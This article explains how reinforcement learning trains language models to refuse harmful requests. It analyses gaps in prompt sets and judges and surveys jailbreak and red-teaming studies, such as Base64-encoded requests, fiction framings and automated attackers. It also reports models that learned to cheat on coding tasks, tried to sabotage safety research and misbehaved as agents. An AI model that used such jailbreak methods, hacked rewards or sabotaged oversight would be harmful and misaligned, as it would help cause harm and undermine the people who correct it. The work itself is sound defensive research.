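# Missing attacks and misjudged attacks: two limits on reinforcement learning for harmlessness

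## How does reinforcement learning teach harmlessness, and where can it miss an attack?

Large language models learn much from their initial training text that their developers do not want them to explain to every user. In a later stage called harmlessness training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests, meaning those whose answers would help someone hurt, cheat or abuse other people, and to keep answering other requests. Part of this training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more common.

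Reinforcement learning teaches harmlessness only through the requests in the training set and the scores the grader gives to the model's answers. An attack can get past this training either because the training set contained nothing like it, or because the grader scored the answers to similar requests wrongly. A user who gets a harmful answer from the finished model can't tell which of these happened, but the first problem is fixed by adding requests like the attack to the training set, and the second by improving the grader.

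### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, the requests it practises on the *prompt set*, and whatever scores its responses the *judge*. One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt from the prompt set.
2. Sample several responses to it from the policy. Sampling involves chance, so one prompt may bring both refusals and full instructions.
3. Have the judge grade each response.
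4. Adjust the policy's internal weights so that responses like the high-graded ones become more likely and responses like the low-graded ones less likely.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, ran this loop on two chat models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Each step sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, so a run of 300 steps produced 76,800 responses. The prompts came from a pool of 12,000: 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary instructions. The judge was Jev, a commercial classifier that returns the probability that a response helps cause harm. On a harmful prompt, the reward was one minus that probability. On the other prompts, the chat model earned reward for not refusing.

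Step 4 works by comparison within the group of responses to one prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, give the usual formula, where r is the reward of a response and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Suppose the judge passes six refusals (reward 1) and fails two harmful answers (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage A of about +0.58 and each harmful answer gets about −1.73. Training pushes the policy towards each refusal and pushes it harder away from each harmful answer. If all eight responses get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

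The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful response. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, Lee and colleagues reduced this rate from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in another, using a version of the reward that also favored helpfulness on harmless prompts. They tested a single response to each of 300 requests. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) count a test case as a successful attack if at least one of several attempts succeeds. More attempts produce a higher rate under this method, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared directly.

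A policy that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so developers also measure *over-refusal*, which is refusing requests the model should answer. In the same two Llama runs, which differed only in their random seed, the refusal rate on 1,319 borderline prompts started at 28.7% (by coincidence the same figure as above) and ended at 42.8% in one run and 22.9% in the other.

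A model learns to refuse blunt requests more easily than *jailbreaks*, which are disguised attacks that seek the same content through rewording, role-play or some other indirection. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model that had learned to refuse, two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It refused the version that began by asking how to light the charge from a distance, but fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise, which asked for the same details.

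### Where prompts and judges come from

Two papers from the AI company Anthropic set the pattern in 2022. In the first, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers as *red-teamers*, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers gathered about 44,000 of these comparisons, along with a larger number about helpfulness, and trained a preference model to predict which response people would prefer. The policy then practised on 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written in imitation of human examples, with the preference model judging its responses. Both sets of prompts mix harmful and ordinary requests.

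Over-refusal appeared at once. Many early policies responded to any sign of displeasure from the user by advising therapy. According to Bai and colleagues, this happened because "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on red-team prompts, and because workers who always chose the worse response gave the judge no examples of good answers to harmful requests.

The second paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), used a language model instead of people to judge harm. The model compared pairs of responses under one of 16 written principles, drawn at random each time, and the team trained the preference model on its choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the initial 182,831 red-team prompts, and a model had written the other 140,335. For the reinforcement learning stage, the team added 491,142 model-written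 red-team prompts and 474,300 for helpfulness. People had thus written about 6% of the roughly 674,000 red-team prompts used to train the policy. The number of prompts does not measure how many kinds of attack they cover, because a model that imitates a handful of examples may produce half a million variations on a few familiar attacks.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make this complaint about fixed collections of attacks in general, which they say are limited in size and lead models to overfit to their patterns. They propose a third source of prompts, an automated attacker that is also trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defender earns reward for resisting. OpenAI uses the resulting attacks to train its released models.

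Current practice combines attacks from several sources. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection drew jailbreak prompts for its open-weight model Beam from its own red team, human attackers at outside vendors, and synthetic attacks. The safety prompts included five harmful ones for every harmless one. Reflection also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably before reinforcement learning, to focus training on the rest.

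Judges have diversified too. Besides preference models, they now include safety classifiers such as Jev, ordinary language models with a grading instruction, and graders that check a response against short written rules, as in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Beam's judge passes an answer to a harmless request and fails a refusal or a change of subject. For harmful requests, it does the reverse. For jailbreaks, the judge, but not the policy, also receives the plain request that the attacker disguised. Reflection found that this extra context made the judge more accurate on encoded requests and on those placed among innocent questions.

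### Prompt coverage and judge coverage

An *attack family* is a group of harmful requests disguised or framed in the same way, such as requests written in a code or presented as fiction. *Prompt coverage* is the share of attack families met in use that appear in the prompt set, and a family missing from the set is a *prompt gap*. *Judge coverage* is the share of attack families met in use for which the judge grades safe responses above harmful ones, and a family for which it fails to do so is a *judge gap*.

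A developer can't look up either share, because nobody has a list of all the disguises that users will try, and the boundaries between families are partly a matter of taste. For a single family, though, both questions have answers, which combine to give four cases.

| | The judge grades the family rightly | The judge grades the family wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **The family is in the prompt set** | No gap: the policy practises on the attack, and safe responses earn more | Judge gap: the policy practises on the attack, and harmful responses earn as much or more |
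| **The family is absent** | Prompt gap: the judge could tell the responses apart but never receives any | Both gaps: the policy gets no practice, and new prompts would bring faulty grades with them |

An example from *Constitutional AI*, in which a crowdworker asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, can go through all four. Suppose the user instead asks for a short-story scene in which an aunt shows her nephew, step by step, how she got onto the neighbour's network. The request sounds harmless, and much of it is. A good response contains the scene but leaves out any method that would work in real life.

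With no gap, the policy writes eight versions of the scene, some of which include a working method. The judge fails those and passes the rest. Over many such prompts, the policy learns to write the scene with the aunt but leave out the method.

Even with the same prompt, training can fail if the judge is faulty. If the judge treats anything inside quotation marks as fiction, it passes all eight scenes and the policy learns nothing. If it also rewards vivid detail, the scenes with the recipe score highest, and training makes them more common.

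In the prompt gap, the judge works, but the prompt set contains only the blunt request and not the story. The policy learns to refuse the blunt request. The judge would fail a scene that gave the recipe in dialogue, but training never produces one for it to grade. How the trained model responds to the story about the aunt then depends on *spillover*, the safety gained on one attack family by training on others. Researchers measure spillover with a *held-out attack*, which they keep out of training and use only for testing.

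In the last case, the story is missing from the prompt set, and the judge would have approved the recipe anyway. The model looks the same as it does with only a prompt gap. Adding stories to the prompt set can help if the judge is sound, but with a judge that approves the recipe, it closes the prompt gap and leaves the judge gap.

The table simplifies judge coverage by treating it as a property of requests alone. The judge grades a response to a prompt, so whether it grades a family correctly depends on what the policy writes. A judge might catch the recipe when it is written as a numbered list but miss it when it is written as banter between an aunt and her nephew. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as the style of the output could raise by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful responses that a judge called safe on the same dataset.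 *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes similar problems when the attack, the responding model or the topic changes.

Training changes what the policy writes, so a judge that covers a family of attacks at the start of training may not cover it by the end. In Anthropic's first paper, the preference model agreed with human choices 74% of the time on responses from the earliest models and 67% on responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning, partly because better responses are harder to rank. Gupta and Joshi cite a steeper drop from outside safety, where a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

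### Naming the judge's errors

A judge can err by passing a harmful response as safe, which is *missed harm*, or by marking a safe response as harmful, which is a *false alarm*. Papers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they don't all assign the terms the same way. Gupta and Joshi call a bad response that gets rewarded a false positive, while Eiras and colleagues call it a false negative because they think of the judge as a detector of harm.

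Missed harmful responses and false alarms need not be equally common. Lee and colleagues compared Jev's verdicts with human labels, counting only verdicts given with at least 93% confidence. On one test set, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and raised no false alarms.

*Discrimination*, or J, combines the two errors into one number. It is the judge's pass rate on safe responses minus its pass rate on harmful ones (statisticians call it Youden's index). A judge that passes 95% of safe responses and 30% of harmful ones has a J of 0.65. A judge that passes everything or fails everything has a J of zero. A pass-or-fail judge covers a family if its J on that family is above zero. J can be zero or negative on one family even when the average over all families is high.

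All of this depends on knowing which responses are harmful, and people disagree about that more than the terms suggest. In Anthropic's first paper, the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Two annotators who labelled 200 late-training responses for Lee and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Some of what looks like a judge gap will be disagreement about what counts as harmful.

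### Failures that neither gap explains

Even when the training prompts include an attack and the judge grades it correctly, the model can still give the harmful answer. One reason is that the policy cannot recognise the request. The judge may see the plain request while the policy sees only the disguised version, and a policy that cannot tell the aunt's story from an innocent one will treat them alike. Model size appears to matter here. Reflection increased the size of the model in its safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The gain was mostly in answering harmless requests, so this is evidence that size affects which requests the policy refuses, and weaker evidence that a larger model resists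 more attacks.

The reward can also be wrong when the safety grade is right. Many developers reward helpfulness as well, and if they add the two scores, a high helpfulness score can outweigh a safety failure. For example, a harmful answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 1. If the safety score is halved before adding, the harmful answer gets 0.9 and the refusal 0.7. Mu and colleagues add the scores but fit the weights so that the total ranks responses in the intended order. Yuan and colleagues multiply the scores instead, so the harmful answer gets 0 however helpful it is, and the refusal gets 0.2.

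Later training can also undo part of what reinforcement learning achieved. Reflection trained its safety model separately and then merged it with a more capable one. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, then fell by 4.4% in the merger. Compliance with harmless requests dropped by 10.5% during reinforcement learning, then recovered by 9.9% in the merger.

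## What does each gap do to the training update?

A prompt gap leaves an attack out of the prompt set, so the sum that updates the policy has no term for it. In a judge gap, the judge misgrades the attack, so the sum includes a term for it that can be too small, zero or of the wrong sign.

### The update for one prompt

Researchers call the method that compares responses within a group *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. According to *Part I* (2025), it comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and it does away with the second network that earlier methods trained to predict rewards. For one prompt with G responses, the policy's weights change by

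η × (1/G) × Σ A · ∇log π(response | prompt)

Here π(response | prompt) is the probability that the policy writes that response, and ∇log π is the direction to move the weights to make the response more likely. The advantage A, calculated as before, sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative A reverses it. The learning rate η scales the step.

Training adds up these steps over all the prompts in a batch. An attack that never appears in a batch contributes nothing, so it makes no difference how well the judge would have graded it. The policy's behaviour on that attack can still change, because the same weights produce all its responses. For an absent attack x′ and a harmful response y′, a small step changes log π(y′ | x′) by roughly

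η × (1/G) × Σ A · [∇log π(response | prompt) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)]

This formula describes spillover. The bracket measures how much the weight changes that make a practised response more likely also make y′ more likely. In the earlier example of the story about the aunt and the neighbour's network, if the policy processes the request much like the blunt request for help with hacking, then making hacking instructions less likely in response to the blunt request also makes them less likely in the story. If the policy processes the request like an innocent one for fiction, the overlap is with ordinary writing prompts, where training rewards full answers, and the instructions in the story could become more likely.

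### Eight responses to one attack

Now suppose the story is in the prompt set and the policy writes eight scenes, of which five are safe and three contain a working method. A correct judge gives the safe scenes a reward of 1 and the harmful ones 0. The group's mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each safe scene gets an advantage of +0.77 and each harmful one −1.29. Faulty judges change these figures as follows.

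| Scenes the judge passes | J in this group | Average advantage of safe scenes | Average advantage of harmful scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 safe, no harmful | 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| All 5 safe, 1 of 3 harmful | 0.67 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| All 5 safe, all 3 harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 safe, all 3 harmful | −0.4 | −0.35 | +0.58 |

A judge biased toward vivid detail might produce the last row by passing all three scenes with the recipe and failing the two dullest safe ones. The six passing scenes then get an advantage of +0.58 each, and the two failing scenes get −1.73 each. The five safe scenes average −0.35, so training pushes the model toward including the recipe.

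In the row where the judge misses one harmful scene, harmful scenes average −0.96, but the missed scene gets +0.58, the same as every safe scene.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that group-relative estimates vary with how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation would change +0.77 and −1.29 to +0.72 and −1.21, but the signs would stay the same.

In the third row, every scene gets the same grade. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group. Silent groups waste computation, so some training systems remove them. The system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch has both passes and failures. On mathematics problems with a reliable answer key, an all-pass group means that the model has mastered the problem. In harmlessness training, it may also mean that the judge misses the harm,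 and the filter removes the group in either case. A judge gap of this kind has the same direct effect as a prompt gap, because the attack adds no term to the update. A developer who counts prompts would still list the attack as covered, since it is in the prompt set.

### How the harmful share moves

In every row of the table, the difference between the two average advantages equals J divided by the group's standard deviation. For the correct judge, J is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the difference between −1.29 and +0.77 is about 2.07. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of training with an unreliable checker on this relation.

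They sort the responses to one prompt into good and bad, which for harmlessness means safe and harmful. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a harmful response. The derivation has three steps.

1. A safe response earns, on average, the judge's pass rate on safe responses, and a harmful one earns the pass rate on harmful responses. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation, σ(p). The advantage gap is therefore J/σ(p).
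2. A single adjustable number z, the logit, sets p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected push on z is −η · p(1−p) · J/σ(p). The factor p(1−p) is there because the comparison needs both kinds of response.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much.

Multiplying these together gives the speed at which the harmful share moves:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1−p)²

The standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1−q)), where q is the judge's overall pass rate on the policy's responses. If there are several kinds of safe and harmful response, the equation has another positive factor, which affects the speed but not the direction.

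Everything in this equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the harmful share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect and the policy drifts only through random sampling. If J is below zero, the harmful share grows until harmful responses dominate. In the eight-scene example, the judge with a J of −0.4 would raise the harmful share about 45% as fast as a perfect judge would lower it.

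As long as J stays above zero, its size affects how long training takes but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

The equation also gives no change in p at two values, p = 1 and p = 0. At p = 1 the policy answers the attack harmfully every time, so a perfect judge fails all eight responses and every advantage is zero. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a refusal that the policy never writes, so the developer has to supply some refusals first, for example through supervised fine-tuning. At p = 0 the policy never answers harmfully, so there is no harmful response for training to discourage or for a bad judge to reward.

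The harmful share of responses changes slowly when it is near 0% or 100%. With a perfect judge, it falls about 127 times faster at 50% than at 1%. If an attack works one time in a hundred, 92% of groups of eight responses contain only safe ones, and those groups provide no training signal. A rare failure can therefore survive a long training run even when the attack is in the prompt set and the judge is right.

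### Testing the theory on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. For each of 10,239 training problems, they sampled eight programs and used unit tests to decide which were correct. Then they corrupted the verdicts at random, with a fixed chance of passing a wrong program and a fixed chance of failing a correct one. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The base model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt, and the trained models scored as follows.

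| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 was larger than any gain at a positive J, which is surprising for so small a negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing models may have written longer and longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the real J further.

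The experiment is weaker evidence that noise does not change the final outcome. Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and the researchers say they can't tell where the curves would have ended. Gupta and Joshi also cite a result the theory does not explain, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. A Qwen model tolerated reversals on 40%.

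The prediction also changes when developers add a KL penalty, as many do, for moving too far from the starting model. Noise then affects where training ends. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiment, but they show that with it the harmful share settles between 0 and 1, where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. If J is positive, the harmful share settles below that of the starting model, though a weaker judge leaves it higher.

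The experiment was about code, so applying any of this to harmlessness is an inference. The derivation doesn't depend on the subject, because it needs two kinds of response and a fixed pass rate for each. If the judge returns a score instead of a verdict, one can replace J with the average score of safe responses minus that of harmful ones.

In code, passing wrong programs hurt more than failing correct ones at the same J of 0.3, but this finding probably does not carry over unchanged to missed harm and false alarms. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same order for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, and to 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

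But the equation suggests that the order depends on where the policy starts. The coding model began with about 87% wrong programs. At that share, the checker whose only error is failing correct programs passes very little, so σ(p) is small and the advantage gap is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the checker whose only error is passing wrong programs. Harmlessness training often begins with a mostly safe policy. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B started with an attack success rate of 28.7%. At that rate, the equation gives a gap of 1.07 for a judge that only misses harm and 0.73 for one that only raises false alarms. These figures assume random errors and very large groups, and the differences are smaller with eight responses per prompt.

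### One J for each attack family

Random errors do little damage because they cancel. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* for a checker that sometimes reverses all its grades for a group, which changes the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens to a random 20% of groups, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so learning slows but keeps its direction. When they trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with 20% of groups reversed, its average score stayed within one percentage point of the run without errors. They did so few runs that the data are also consistent with a loss of almost three points.

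The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they point out that this does not simulate a checker with persistent blind spots. If the checker instead always reversed its grades on the same 20% of prompts, its average J would still be 0.6. But J would be 1 on 80% of the prompts and −1 on the other 20%, where there would be no correct grades to offset the errors.

Harmlessness judges are likely to err in this second way. A judge that takes anything in quotation marks for fiction will do so every time the story comes up. Measuring J separately for each attack family is therefore more useful than averaging it across families, which can mislead badly. For example, a judge with a J of 0.9 on 90% of the prompts and −0.1 on the other 10% has an average J of 0.8. That average looks good, but training pushes the policy the wrong way on the 10%.

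The push toward harmful responses can be stronger than the pass-rate difference of −0.1 would imply. Suppose the judge passes 95% of safe and 5% of harmful responses on the well-graded families, and 85% of safe and 95% of harmful responses on the misgraded one. If every family starts with a harmful share of 30%, the advantage gap is 1.93 on the well-graded families and −0.31 on the misgraded one. The harmful share in the misgraded family therefore rises about one sixth as fast as it falls in the others. This is partly because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation σ(p), which is small when the judge passes nearly everything, so the division enlarges the gap.

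The overall attack success rate, the usual measure of progress, would not reveal the problem. If training reduced the rate from 30% to 2% on the well-graded families but raised it to 60% on the misgraded one, the overall rate would still fall from 30% to 7.8%.

Real checkers concentrate their errors like this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using the tasks' original tests as the reward and a much larger set to find what those tests missed. On the 77 tasks that an audit had flagged before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Zhang argues that averages are too coarse for checking the quality of a reward, even though the faulty tests did little measurable harm to average performance in this experiment.

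Those tests err mainly by accepting wrong programs, and a checker that accepts every correct program can't have a negative J on any task. A harmlessness judge can also reject safe responses, as it does when it marks down a dull scene, so its J on a family can become negative.

The equation describes one prompt at a time, but all prompts share the policy's weights. Training on the 90% of prompts that are graded well may also change the policy's behaviour on the misgraded family and outweigh the faulty reward there. A negative J gives only the direction in which that family's own prompts push the policy. The policy's final behaviour also depends on the updates from other prompts.

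### When errors depend on the style of the response

The equation also assumes that every harmful response to a prompt has the same chance of passing. Suppose that in the table row where the judge misses one harmful scene, the two it catches are numbered lists and the one it misses is banter. J is 0.67, and the equation predicts steady progress towards safety.

At first, training makes the lists less likely and the safe scenes more likely, but it also makes the banter more likely. As the lists disappear, the judge misses a growing share of the remaining harmful scenes, so J on what the policy now writes falls from 0.67 towards zero. Once only safe scenes and banter are left, the judge passes everything and the updates stop, with some of the recipes still there.

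How many remain depends on which responses were most common before training. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, when a checker rewards several kinds of response equally, the kind that is most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. If safe scenes were much more common than banter to begin with, they may nearly replace it, even though the judge never graded them higher. A policy that initially produced more banter could shift further toward it while the judge's pass rate climbed to 100%.

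Zhang found that in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program was wrong. All the positive advantage in those groups therefore went to wrong programs.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave an arithmetic checker errors that depended on the wording or content of the response. They concluded that J is a poor guide to how training with such errors turns out. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet developed a counterpart to Rad and colleagues' theory for errors that a policy can learn to trigger. The equation still gives the direction at any moment, if one uses the J for the responses the policy is writing then.

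### Why a low average error is no guarantee

Many judges are reward models, which developers train on graded responses until the average error is small. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a small average error does not guarantee a good policy.

A policy's *regret* is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least L, and its responses make up less than a fraction ε of the reward model's training data. Then there is a reward model with an average error of at most ε for which this bad policy is the best one.

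The proof constructs such a reward model. The model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which it gives a top score. The training data contain so few of these responses that the average error barely increases.

The researchers give the example of a chatbot that provides bomb-making instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose 40 of 100,000 graded responses are harmful answers in this style. Getting all 40 completely wrong would add only 0.0004 to a reward model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a policy that maximized that model's reward could give harmful answers in this style to every dangerous question.

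A small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the training data give every possible response some probability. But the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest combination of prompt and response. Language allows so many responses that no developer could make the error that small. The team also proves that the problem remains with a KL penalty, as long as every prompt has some bad response that the starting model is unlikely enough to write.

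These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can lead to a bad policy, but not how often training would produce such a reward model. The researchers expect deep learning to do better than the worst case and offer the theorem as only one possible explanation for jailbreaks. The theorem also applies to a policy that fully maximizes the learned reward. Real training may never reach that point, because the harmful share changes very slowly when the policy almost never writes the response in question.

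A jailbreak can remove that last protection. If the attacker's prompt asks for cat emojis, the policy may write in that style in most of its eight responses. If the attack is then added to the prompt set, the judge will regularly score a kind of response that was rare in its own training data.

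## How far does safety training reach attacks that were not among its prompts?

A trained model's response to an attack missing from its training prompts depends on how far training on the other attacks generalizes. Results differ widely. In one experiment, training on one family of attacks left most others almost as effective as before. In another, training on conversations about health made a model cheat less on programming tasks.

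### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why safety training fails to reach some attacks. It proposes that a model's abilities generalize more widely than its safety training does, a failure it calls *mismatched generalization*. The model learns many skills from the huge and varied text of its initial training, while safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs. An attacker can therefore look for an input that the model understands but that safety training never covered.

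The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused to say what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the same question was encoded in Base64. OpenAI's GPT-4 also gave harmful answers to encoded requests. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, although the attack worked best with both.

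In terms of the spillover formula, the model may process the encoded question so differently from the plain one that training it to refuse the plain question hardly changes its answer to the encoded one.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on this idea and on another that they call competing objectives, in which the prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. These attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. The models are long out of date, so the figure is now of historical interest. It also counts successes from both causes together, and competing objectives can defeat a model even on attacks it was trained on.

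The team had not seen either company's training data. They inferred that Base64 was missing because such inputs are so unnatural. They also expected the mismatch to be worse in larger models, which have more skills, unless developers extended safety training to match.

### From chat to agents

A developer can test the hypothesis better than an outsider because it knows which prompts it used. Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests where they acted as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks. The company considered whether its safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether other training had caused it, or whether safety training had left this setting out. It now thinks the omission was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use.

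MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar split in a 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Using more varied safety prompts was one of three remedies that worked. The success of that remedy supports the idea of a prompt gap, provided the judge graded responses to the new prompts about as well as responses to the old ones.

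*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers a reason why safety training on chat and a handful of agentic tasks may not be enough to make a model safe on other tasks. In its experiments, some models learned by imitating a teacher that did tasks safely, and others by imitating a teacher that ignored safety. Both learned the training tasks about equally easily, but safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The paper's explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, an agent clearing out temporary data needs to delete files, but an agent tidying an archive could do serious harm by deleting them. The experiments used imitation, not reinforcement learning, so they bear on how hard it is to generalize safe behaviour whatever the training method.

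The effects of safety training can carry over to new agentic tasks if the underlying rule stays the same. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied models that could profit by exceeding the limits of their permission. Training them to respect the limit reduced profitable violations on 24 new tasks, including when the permission was worded differently. It also worked when each account had its own limit, although training had used only a single overall limit. When the researchers widened the permission, the model used it, which suggests it had learned to follow the limit and not just to hold back.

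### Training on a wider range of attacks

A narrower question is whether training a model on some kinds of jailbreak protects it against others. Several teams have tested this by training a language model to write the attacks.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison. Its attacker learned to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. The attacker received no examples of jailbreaks, only a reward for rewrites that drew a detailed answer to the original request. The team then trained Llama on about 800 blunt requests and about 800 successful rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, a harmful answer scored 0 and a refusal scored at least 0.55, with a bonus if a language model rated the refusal highly.

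Llama had complied with all of these rewrites before training, so it began close to the point where every response gets the same grade and the update is zero. After reinforcement learning, it refused 48% of the rewrites. The team then used supervised fine-tuning on Llama's best refusals to make the behaviour more consistent, so the results below come from both methods.

To find out whether the choice of attacks mattered, they repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR, an older attack in which a language model rewords a request after each refusal. They kept the base model, grading and settings the same. They tested both versions with 200 harmful requests from two public collections. The harm score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer, and the table averages the scores across the two collections.

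| Attack used in the test | How it works | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Rewords the request after each refusal | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | Explores several lines of rewording at once | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | Mutates and recombines prompts | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | Uses techniques of persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
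| Translation | Uses languages with little training text | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on the CHASE prompts lowered the mean score over all five attacks by 43.2%, and training on the PAIR prompts lowered it by 28.6%. This comparison favors the PAIR prompts because PAIR was one of the five attacks. On the other four, which neither prompt set contained, the PAIR prompts lowered the score by only about 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE prompts. Even on TAP, which is closely related to PAIR, the PAIR prompts lowered the score by only 11%.

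Only the attack prompts differed, so this is good evidence that spillover depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and automatic graders scored all the tests. Neither prompt set helped against translation, where the score started low and rose slightly.

Spillover also looks larger when the test uses ready-made prompts. On PAIR prompts from a public collection, the CHASE-trained model had an attack success rate of zero. A live PAIR attack, which could adapt to the model's refusals, still reached a harm score of 0.57 on requests from the same collection. The two tests used different graders, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Repeating the cycle of attack and defence lowered the mean score on the five attacks from 0.27 after one round to 0.12 after three.

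### Attackers that keep learning

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model trains as both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a request and the defender answers it, so new attacks appear as the model learns to resist the old ones. The judge was WildGuard, a safety classifier.

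Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, only as a defender against a fixed set of attacks. They tested the results on 11 safety benchmarks. One used disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the plain requests for training. The original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of these disguised requests. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51.4%, and self-play reduced it to 27.2%. The gap was smaller when both versions also had supervised fine-tuning to preserve their conversational quality, with rates of 50.5% for fixed attacks and 37.2% for self-play. Across all 11 benchmarks, the researchers put self-play's advantage in this last comparison at 17.3%.

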